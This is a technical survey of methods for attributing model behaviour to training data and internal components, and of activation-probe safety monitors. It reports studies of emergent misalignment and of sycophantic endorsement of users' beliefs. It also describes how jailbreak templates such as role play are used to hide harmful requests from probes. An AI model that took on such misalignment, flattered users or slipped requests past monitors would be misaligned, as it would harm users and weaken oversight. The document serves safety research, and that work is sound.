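In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) identified five reasons why the standard influence formula often disagrees with retraining.

Three of the differences between influence estimates and retraining results come from a mismatch between the formula and the retraining procedure. Retraining usually starts from the original untrained weights and can settle on a different solution, whereas the formula starts from the trained model. Researchers also add a *damping* term to the Hessian to make it invertible, and this term acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights. Finally, most training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so if a researcher continues training without $x$, much of the change comes from the extra training rather than from removing $x$.

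The remaining two, from the linear approximation and the inexact inversion of the Hessian, are errors in the ordinary sense. For most of the neural networks, they were at least ten times smaller than the first three.

Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity that the formula does approximate, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). Write $\theta^s$ for the trained parameters and $N$ for the number of training examples. The PBRF is the set of parameters $\theta$ that minimises

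$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\,\ell(x;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta-\theta^s \rVert^2$$

$D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the trained model's prediction, so the first term keeps the model's predictions close to what they were. The second term rewards a higher loss on $x$, so the model partly unlearns it. The third keeps the parameters close to their trained values, and $\lambda$ sets how strictly. The PBRF is the trained model after it has unlearned $x$ a little while changing as little else as possible.

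The table shows rank correlations between influence estimates and three references, for networks that classify handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

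Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples per network, so the individual correlations are rough, but influence estimates correlated most strongly with the PBRF for every network. For logistic regression, a simple model with a single best solution, the estimates also matched ordinary retraining.

"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" concludes that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), rather than the effect of retraining that people assume they estimate. This is a reasonable reading of the results, but its value depends on what a developer wants to know. The PBRF can identify mislabelled examples. It does not directly show whether a model would still have learned to deceive users if a document had been missing from the start, since that is a question about retraining. Adopting the PBRF as a reference because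 influence functions agree with it is also risky. Agreement shows that the computation is right, but someone still has to show that the PBRF is useful for the task.

### Looking for data with a known property

Most developers want the top of the ranking to contain the data responsible for a behaviour and don't need the rest. To test this in *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained one GPT-2-style model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had the property. They kept only the test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which is good evidence that the removed sentences mattered. Then they checked how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential had the property.

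To focus the ranking, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on a wrong version of the test sentence, such as "The boy hurt herself", from its influence on the correct one, "The boy hurt himself". These are the best results for the largest models:

| Property | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (quantifiers after "there") | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
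| "The boy hurt himself" (reflexive pronouns) | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on a general corpus | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all the grammatical patterns and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was always the weakest.

Sindlinger and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. It found reflexive pronouns with 100% precision. This is not very surprising, because the correct and incorrect sentences differ in exactly the word that a keyword search looks for. BM25 matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on everything else. For facts, subtracting the wrong version left little more than the answer's name to search for.

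A low percentage here doesn't always mean the influence method was wrong. Most of the other sentences in the top ten for grammar were related to the pattern. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The removal experiment shows that sentences with the property mattered as a group, but doesn't show that the others were irrelevant.

This defense is weaker for facts. In K-FAC's top-ten lists for the Wikipedia model, 66% of sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. By another measure, 22% were fragments with no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to dividing each score by the length of the gradient, which gives extra weight to a single name in a very short text. But removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage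 points, so the models may really have learned many facts from indirect evidence.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided that ambiguity by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, which it could only have learned from documents they had written. EK-FAC found 70% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but only 45% when each had 50. Part of the problem was the loss. Write $p$ for the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The gradient of the usual loss is

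$$\nabla \ell_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla \ell_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the log-odds loss is $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the model has learned a fact so well that $p$ is 0.99, the usual loss shrinks the gradient of that token by a factor of 100. The most informative token in the document then almost disappears from the score, and hundreds of irrelevant tokens drown out what is left.

Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. They then tested these changes on a separate set of real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. The drop in factual accuracy grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC, and from 7% to 23% for a plain gradient product. A better curvature estimate would not have fixed the error that these changes addressed.

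Keyword search did well on the invented facts too, because each had a distinctive name. Jiao and colleagues then changed the names in the supporting evidence, for instance from Microsoft to Google, so that they no longer matched the query. On Llama-3.2-1B, keyword search (BM25) then found 24% of the supporting examples in its top 50, compared with 58% for gradient similarity. A developer looking for a particular phrase may as well start with keyword search, but it is likely to miss evidence that uses other words.

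### Filtering bad advice

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after narrow fine-tuning. For example, a model fine-tuned to give bad career advice may also give dangerous answers about medicine. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* whether influence scores could find the training examples that do most to cause it.

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. The model then answered 44 unrelated questions ten times each, and an AI judge rated about 45% of the answers misaligned. The researchers computed each training example's influence on these ratings, removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, using 12 random seeds for each way of choosing which examples to remove.

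| Examples removed (20% of the training set) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that estimates how harmful a text is. Removing the examples it rated most harmful made no significant difference, so the influence scores must have reflected something that WildGuard's ratings did not. The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When the researchers split the ranked data into tenths and trained a model on each, misalignment generally rose with the influence score. Scores computed from half of the test questions worked about as well on the full set, so the filter wasn't just fitted to particular questions.

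EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity. The filter was usually less effective when the scores were computed on a different model, which is a problem for anyone hoping to save money by using a smaller model to compute them.

Paulo and colleagues can't explain why the influential examples matter. They had an AI judge rate the advice on wrongness, potential for harm, subtlety and other qualities. Wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more influence, but selecting examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. The influence scores therefore don't give developers a general rule for writing safer data.

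After the filter removed the most influential fifth of the training examples, the model still gave misaligned answers about 40% of the time. Other experiments showed that low-influence examples could produce misalignment on their own. Removing all the bad data is better if a classifier can recognise it all. In tests by Jiao and colleagues, the two best safety classifiers, one of them WildGuard, picked out toxic examples better than any influence method, although some other classifiers did worse than most influence methods. The two best classifiers' lead grew when the dataset also contained safe replies to toxic requests, which influence methods often flagged.

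### Weak scores and useful groups

Influence scores can predict the effects of individual examples poorly and still be useful for filtering a dataset. Suppose the scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects, and both follow a bell curve. About a third of the examples in the top-scoring fifth will then have a below-average effect, so a developer who blames one of them for the behaviour will often be wrong. But the average effect of that fifth is 0.42 standard deviations above the mean, while the average of a random fifth of a 5,900-example dataset would typically differ from the mean by only about 0.03, so removing the top-scoring fifth should make a clear difference.

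This does not account for EK-FAC's LDS of 0.257 in the Bergson test, because the LDS already measures groups. Those groups are random, and if effects add up, a method's correlation is the same for them as for single examples, since the errors accumulate as fast as the signal. A filter works because it takes its group from one end of the ranking, and a correlation of 0.257 may be enough for that.

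The argument also depends on the errors being mostly unrelated to each other. If a method overrates every short fragment, as in the Buenos Aires example, a larger group just contains more fragments. In Vitel and Chhabra's tests on Llama-3.2 1B, the filters did no better overall than removing examples at random, which shows that a group can fail too.

The effects of individual documents also may not add up to their combined effect. Suppose 50 documents state the same fact and any 49 of them are enough to teach it. Removing one changes nothing, so leave-one-out retraining gives each document a score of zero, and the scores sum to zero. But removing all 50 prevents the model from learning the fact. Even this compute-intensive reference measurement therefore gives no sign of the combined effect, and an approximation that reproduced it perfectly wouldn't either.

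Lee and colleagues saw something similar in their arithmetic models. The training data included worked examples, single sums, descriptions in words and short programs. Individual worked examples often had large scores, but about as many were scored as harmful as helpful, and the average was close to zero. Adding up the scores would have suggested that the worked examples hardly mattered as a group. When the researchers removed all of them and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random.

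The rankings of single blocks also changed almost completely when Lee and colleagues varied the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, with correlations of at most 0.09 between runs. The kinds of data with the most extreme scores stayed much the same. Paulo and colleagues found more stable rankings in fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds, perhaps because every run started from the same trained model. For a model trained from scratch, a single document's contribution may only be meaningful for a particular run.

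## Estimating which parts of a model cause a behaviour

Influence scores link a behaviour to training data. Researchers also want to know which parts of the trained model produce the behaviour, for example which attention heads make a model repeat a user's mistake. The reference measurement is activation patching, which needs no retraining but requires a separate run of the model for every part.

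### Activation patching and its cost

To study how models keep track of names, Kramár and colleagues use the prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Jessica". In a second prompt Ashley gives the drink, and the expected answer is "Michael". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
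2. Run it on the first prompt again, but replace one component's output with its saved value from the second prompt.
3. Record how much the score for "Jessica" changes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every component, and then for enough other pairs of prompts to get a reliable average.

Patching components one at a time takes one run per component for each prompt pair, multiplied by the number of tokens if the researcher wants a separate result for each position. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) patched 64 components of an 8-billion-parameter model, the attention and the small network in each of its 32 layers, which took about 30 minutes for one pair of texts. The small networks in that model contain 458,752 units (neurons), and patching them one by one at the same speed would take about five months.

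Kramár and colleagues note that activation patching can underestimate a component's normal contribution to the output, because later components sometimes compensate for the patched one.

When researchers patch only part of an activation and train an algorithm to choose the part, the chosen part often changes the output more than the whole activation does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain why in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Suppose that replacing the whole activation moves the answer by 2, because one direction in it moves the answer by 6 and the rest moves it back by 4. An algorithm trained to produce large effects will pick that direction, and the measured effect will be 6. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, a direction learned this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire prompt did. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers instead trained the algorithm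 to match the effect of replacing the prompt. Copying the whole activation is a safer reference because it involves no training.

### Direct logit attribution

The fastest shortcut uses the running sum inside the model. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a *logit*, and converts these scores into probabilities. The final activation $h$ is the sum of everything the components added, so the logit of a token $t$ is a sum too:

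$$\text{logit}(t) = u_t \cdot h = \sum_i u_t \cdot c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the output of component $i$, and $u_t$ is the list of weights that the model uses to score token $t$. *Direct logit attribution* uses each component's term in this sum as its score, so a single run gives the scores of all components. The model rescales $h$ just before this step, but the formula treats the scale as fixed.

The method leaves out everything that happens between a component and the output. In a toy model, activations have only two entries, and the score for the correct answer is the first entry. Components A and C act first, then D, then B. On the comparison prompt, all four output zero.

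| Component | What it does | Output | Direct attribution | Fall in the score after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Writes 3 in the second entry | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| B | Copies the second entry into the first | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| C | Writes 2 in the first entry | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| D | Erases what C wrote | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |

A gets an attribution of zero because it affects the answer only through B, which copies A's output. But if A outputs zero, B has nothing to copy and the answer's score falls from 3 to 0. C gets an attribution of 2, but patching it doesn't change the score because D, which erases C's output, then has nothing to erase.

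Components like A are common. A language model predicts the next token from the activation at the last position, so components at earlier positions have no direct effect on the prediction, as Kramár and colleagues point out. In the prompt about the bar, this applies to everything the model computes at the first "Michael".

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a real case like C in a small four-layer model. The output of one attention head in the first layer stays in the running sum until the third layer, where six of the eight heads write roughly its negative and together remove about 91% of it. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from those six heads, 91% of it remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% normally. The six heads therefore erase the output because they read it, not by coincidence.

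The researchers then wrote four prompts for which direct attribution gave the first head a high score. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", after which the model gives "bottom" a higher probability than "top". Replacing the head's input with 300 unrelated texts hardly changed its attribution, so the head can't have been using the prompt to raise "bottom" above "top". The same test greatly changed the attributions of four other high-scoring heads. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which cancels constant contributions like this one, and also using activation patching. They studied one head in one small model, so their result shows that erasure can make direct attribution misleading, but not how often it does.

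Direct attribution did better in *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), which covers 18 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The negative contributions typically totalled seven times the net contribution in favour of the predicted token, so any ranking by absolute size includes thousands of components. Oskin counted only the components needed to reach 90% of the net contribution, which came to 53 in a model the size of GPT-2. The model still chose the same token when Oskin kept eight components and set every other component at that position to zero. Eight random components were never enough in 115 predictions. However, Oskin left the earlier positions intact, so the test provides little evidence about components like A.

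The same paper gives a reason to trust direct attribution more in late layers. What a component writes before the second layer keeps only about a tenth of its direction by the end of the model, while what a component writes in the last third can keep up to eight tenths. Using the output weights to study links between components in the middle of the model can hide those links completely. When Oskin scored the writing component with the output weights and the reading component in its own layer's terms, the correlation was −0.02. With both scored in the reading layer's terms, the correlation for the same links was 0.28.

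Nadaf's comparison was less favourable to attribution. It used two *reward models*, which score answers during the training of other models. A reward model outputs a single score instead of a logit for each token, but that score splits into contributions in the same way. Attribution took about 10 seconds for each pair of answers, and patching took half an hour. Their rankings of the 64 components had an average correlation of −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. For one pair of answers, the small network in the last layer had the highest attribution, 5.6, but almost no effect when patched. The small network in the first layer had the largest patching effect, 30.3, but an unremarkable attribution.

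Nadaf attributes the weak effects of late layers to redundancy, since other parts of the model can compensate. This can't explain the result for the last network, because only rescaling and the final projection come after it. That network may add about the same amount to the reward of good and bad answers, so swapping one for the other would change little. The large effect of the first layer is not very informative either, because every later layer depends on it. The correlations come from only three pairs of answers per model, so the exact values could easily be different in a larger test.

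### Attribution patching

Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the output score with respect to that activation ($\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$). The estimate also includes effects that pass through later components, and two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to compute it for every component. In the toy model, it estimates all four components' effects correctly because every step is linear. For example, the slope for C is zero because D subtracts whatever C adds.

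Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used these estimates to look for *circuits*, connected groups of components that carry out a task. They estimated the effect of every connection between components, kept the connections with the largest estimates and compared them with circuits other researchers had worked out by hand. On two of three tasks, this method recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, an automated search that uses real activation patching and needs far more runs. On the third, one version of ACDC did better.

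The estimates were poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with the effects of real patches in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. But recovering a circuit takes only a rough ranking, so a twofold error matters little if the connections in the circuit have estimates far from those outside it. On the name-tracking task, connections in the circuit tended to have estimates further from zero, and only six connections outside it had estimates beyond ±0.25.

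The researchers acknowledge that the reference circuits, which came from human analysis, are probably imperfect. The results also improved when they ran ACDC, which uses real patching, on just the connections that attribution patching had kept.

Some researchers use the KL divergence as the output score, but the estimates then fail. The KL divergence measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. Before any patch it is zero, its lowest possible value, so its slope is also zero. Every component therefore gets an estimate of zero, which a researcher would notice is wrong.

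### Saturation and cancellation

A single component with a large effect can still get a tiny estimate. Kramár and colleagues traced many of these underestimates to attention. An attention head calculates how much weight to give an earlier token by comparing two lists of numbers, a *query* from the current token and a *key* from the earlier one, to get an attention score. If the other tokens' scores stay fixed, the weight follows an S-shaped curve as this score changes.

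The straight-line estimate fails on the flat top of this curve, a problem called *saturation*, and it gets worse quickly as the score rises. For a patch from 6 to −6, the estimate is too small by a factor of more than 30. For a patch from 10 to −10, the weight drops from 0.99995 to 0.00005, but the slope at 10 is only about 0.000045, so the estimated drop is

$$20 \times 0.000045 = 0.0009$$

which is too small by a factor of about 1,100.

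The fix recalculates the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and uses the slope only for the rest of the model. If the output score falls by 3 for each unit of attention the token loses, the ordinary estimate for this patch is 0.0027 and the corrected one is 3.0. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model.

Attribution patching can also miss a component because of *cancellation*, when its direct and indirect effects nearly offset each other. Suppose a component raises the output score by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.5. If attribution patching overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, it estimates the total effect as 5.0 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

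To catch such cases, the researchers repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute sizes of the estimates. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 5.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and the other ten passes still give 0.05 each. The sum is divided by 11, because the pass that blocks the component's own layer doesn't count, which gives 0.5. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence, but the component now ranks about where it should. In Pythia-12B, an open model, this method corrected three especially bad misses among the neurons. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

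Kramár and colleagues tested the method with both fixes, which they call AtP*, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Even without the fixes, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any other method they tried, including patching components in groups. AtP* still missed a small minority of components. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so blocking the gradients helps less when researchers average over many prompts.

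### Errors from the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang asked where the remaining error comes from. The true effect of a patch can be written as

$$\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta \;+\; \text{remainder}$$

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. In the second, $H$ measures how the slope of the output score changes as the activation changes. (Influence functions use the same letter for the curvature of the training loss.) The remainder is small if the patch is small. The *reliability score* compares the second term with the first:

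$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\lvert \delta^\top H\,\delta \rvert}{2\,\lvert \hat{\Delta} \rvert}$$

The curvature of the patched neuron alone doesn't predict the error, although it takes almost no compute to calculate. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. Most of the error therefore comes from what later parts of the network do with the patched value. This doesn't show that the fix for attention fails, because that fix recalculates an attention step exactly and this test was on neurons. Zhang and Wang left AtP* out of their main comparison because it works on different components.

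Adding the second term to the estimate corrects for the network's curvature. If the patch is large, the method splits it into several smaller steps and corrects each one. For the patch from 10 to −10, a single correction raises the predicted drop in attention from 0.0009 to 0.01, while five corrected steps raise it to 0.86. The true drop is 0.9999.

The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

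| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps cut the error for names by 82%. On Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. The correction helped less for facts, where five steps cut the error by 21% on Gemma-2-2B, 23% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 6 to 8% on the other three models tested. On Gemma-2-2B, the five-step correction still left an error of 40.7% for facts, and a different method that uses the slope at ten points along the patch left 40.6%. Enough small steps should in theory add up to the true effect, but because two different methods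 left almost the same error, more steps probably wouldn't help much, and the remaining error may have some cause other than curvature.

The correction can improve the estimates for individual components. In GPT-2, a head that helps detect repeated names had the 7th-largest true effect on the name-tracking task, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

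On Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had estimates that far off. The score worked much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, which matter least anyway.

The bigger problem is the amount of compute the correction needs. Correcting one head on one prompt takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching that head takes a single forward pass and gives the exact answer. The reliability score needs the same calculation as the correction. Zhang and Wang mostly compare their method's compute with that of other gradient methods, some of which are far slower. One would take about 25 days on a GPU for a single task with an 8-billion-parameter model. But a researcher who suspects that the estimate for a head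 is wrong may as well patch the head, so the paper is more useful for explaining why the estimates fail than for saving compute.

### Two robot models

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) applied attribution patching to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. They changed the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and estimated how much each layer's attention output contributed to the change in the movements. They then checked the estimates by patching some of the layers.

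For GR00T N1.7, the estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with the true effects. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is not significantly different from zero. The worst errors came from instructions with changed directions. In four layers of π0.5, attribution patching gave estimates between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the true effects were between −0.05 and −0.35. A researcher who saw only the estimates would have concluded that these layers hardly mattered. Leaving out the changed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't fully explain the low correlation.

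Kramár and colleagues had warned that attribution patching might work less well for whole layers than for single heads or neurons, because replacing a layer's output is a larger change. This may partly explain the result for π0.5, but the researchers patched whole layers in GR00T N1.7 too. The two models differ in several ways, including how the instruction reaches the part that generates movements, and nobody has tested which difference matters. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that the method will work on another, even when both models do the same job.

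### Features behind misaligned answers

OpenAI has used attribution to find out why models give misaligned answers, looking for *features* instead of heads or neurons. To find features, researchers train a separate network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is a feature, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as outrage or fraud.

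Researchers can test whether a feature causes a behaviour by *steering* the model, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Another model then grades the answers. OpenAI's autoencoders typically have about 2 million features, far too many to test this way, so researchers need a shortcut to choose which ones to try.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared two shortcuts. OpenAI's earlier method picks the features whose activation differs most between a misaligned model and an aligned one. The newer method estimates how much each feature contributed to a misaligned answer. For a feature with direction $d_i$ at one token of the prompt, the estimate is

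$$-(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where $a$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the answer. A feature scores highly if it is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely. The researchers average this over the prompt and subtract the result for an acceptable answer to the same prompt.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose one feature is 5 units more active in the misaligned model, and each unit adds 0.1 to a score for how likely the bad answer is. Another feature is only 1 unit more active, but that unit adds 2 to the score. The first feature has the larger difference in activation, but the second contributes four times as much to the answer (2 compared with 0.5).

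Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the attribution and activation methods on a model fine-tuned to give false health information, which had become misaligned more broadly, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first model and 148 for the second, and steered with the top 100 features from each method. For both models, the attribution list contained more features that could make the behaviour more or less common, and the average effect was larger. Attribution also needs only the misaligned model, whereas the activation method needs a closely related aligned model for comparison.

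Attribution ranked the same feature first in both cases. This "provocative" feature responds to angry political writing. Steering aligned models with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate endorsements by 40%, more than any other feature tested.

These results favour attribution for choosing which features to test, but they don't show how many important features it missed. The researchers steered with at most 200 features in each case, so a stronger one could be among the roughly 2 million that neither list included. Steering also shows what a feature can do when pushed hard, while the formula estimates what it did in the original answers. A feature that was barely active in those answers might still steer the model strongly.

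### When the estimates are good enough for screening

Attribution patching makes most sense when there are too many components to patch and the researcher only wants a shortlist. For whole layers and short prompts, there are few enough to patch them all. For heads and neurons, the researcher can use the estimates to choose which components to actually patch first. The researcher should still patch everything on the shortlist before reporting the size of an effect.

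Patching the shortlisted components doesn't show whether the estimates missed any important ones below the cut. Kramár and colleagues propose a way to check for these without patching each component. They set aside the components with the highest estimates and patch many random groups of the rest. If one of the remaining components has a large effect, groups that contain it will change the output more, on average, than groups without it. With enough groups, the researchers can say with 99% confidence, for example, that no missed component has an effect above a certain size. The calculation assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, which isn't always true.

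Random checks can also improve the estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that attribution patching's errors on a single prompt tend to go in the same direction for many components. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of neurons with high, medium and low estimates, takes the median error and adds it to the estimates of all the neurons it hasn't patched. It uses the rest of its patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17 to 26% lower than when the researchers used the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. But both approaches found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so the correction adds little for someone who only needs a shortlist.

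The sample has to include neurons with low estimates. Applying the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates to the other neurons increased the average error in eight of nine settings. Checking only neurons with large estimates creates the same verification bias as reading only flagged transcripts.

Zhang and colleagues used the errors in a head's estimates on earlier prompts to correct the estimate of its average effect on new ones. This reduced the error by 75 to 79% on a task about facts, but increased it by 52% on name tracking in Qwen2.5-7B. The increase may have occurred because they measured errors only for the heads with large estimates on each earlier prompt, and a head's error on prompts where its estimate is large may not be typical.

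The number of real patches needed also varies a lot between tasks. Patching neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B in order of their estimates brought the total error down to 1% of the total effect after 32 patches for a subject-verb agreement task, 2,416 for a task about names and 5,664 for one about facts. A researcher can't tell from the estimates alone which kind of task they have, but patching a few dozen randomly chosen components would give some idea, and would probably also expose a failure as complete as the one in π0.5.

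## Safety probes that read one token or an average

Developers who offer a model to the public want to know when someone asks it for help with something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. They could have a second language model read every prompt, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that this may double the compute if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe needs far less because it reuses activations that the first model calculates anyway.

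A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 activations at each layer, but the developer needs one verdict on the whole prompt. Every probe therefore needs a rule for combining these activations, and much of what a probe misses depends on that rule.

### From token scores to one verdict

The simplest probes are linear. Write $a_t$ for the activation at token $t$ in one layer. From labelled examples the probe learns a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, which give each token a score:

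$$s_t = w \cdot a_t + b$$

A high score means that the activation resembles those of harmful training examples. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared several rules for turning the scores of $n$ tokens into one score. These are the main ones:

| Rule | Score for the whole text | What has to stay in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ | Nothing |
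| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t s_t$ | A running sum |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | The highest score so far |
| Attention | $\sum_t e^{q \cdot a_t} s_t \,/\, \sum_t e^{q \cdot a_t}$ | Two running sums |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_t \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} s_{t-j}$ | The last $k$ scores and the highest mean so far |

In the attention rule, the probe learns a second list of weights, $q$, which sets how much each token counts. Many papers convert the final score to a number between 0 and 1, so that a score of 0 becomes 0.5, and use 0.5 as the threshold.

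All these rules require little computation. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B contains 8,192 numbers, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a mean probe takes 8,192 operations per token and an attention probe takes twice that. A last-token probe needs only one score for the whole text. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 billion operations per token, roughly a million times as many as the attention probe. The differences between the rules are negligible by comparison, so nobody has to accept a less accurate rule to save computing time once the probe is running.

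Researchers still use several kinds of probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) covers last-token, mean and attention probes. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for recognising environmental content, and the maximum across tokens worked best for social and governance content.

### SafeSwitch and the last token

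The activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. This makes it a reasonable place to look for a summary of what the user wants.

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built a safety system called SafeSwitch on this idea. One small network reads the last token of the prompt and estimates the probability that the request is harmful. Another estimates the probability that the model will comply, which is easier after the model has written a few tokens of its answer. SafeSwitch multiplies the two:

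$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = p_{\text{harmful}} \times p_{\text{comply}}$$

If the result is above 0.5, SafeSwitch adds extra weights, called a refusal head, to the step that turns the final activation into token probabilities. These weights make the model likely to decline and explain why.

On Llama-3.1-8B, SafeSwitch cut the model's compliance with harmful requests from 58.1% to 6.6% on the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The refusal head was trained on requests from that same benchmark, and when it was trained only on a different one, the model complied with 29.6% of the harmful requests. SafeSwitch also made the model somewhat worse at answering harmless requests that look harmful.

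For every harmful request in the probes' training data, GPT-4 wrote a harmless one with the same sentence structure, so the probes could not tell them apart by writing style alone. But Han and colleagues noticed that the probes often missed a harmful request hidden among harmless ones. One missed prompt asked for an explanation of quantum computers, a routine piece of code and an insulting remark about someone's parenting.

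### The same requests inside other text

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) measured this weakness in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the part of SafeSwitch that recognises harmful requests. The probes had been trained only on plain prompts. Doda first gave them plain harmful requests that were not in the training data, then put the same requests inside templates that people use to get around safety training, such as role play. Each model received 900 of these embedded prompts.

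Doda also used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts on sensitive-sounding subjects. These prompts pose a similar difficulty to "How do I kill a mosquito in my room?", which the probes wrongly flagged in Han and colleagues' tests.

| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
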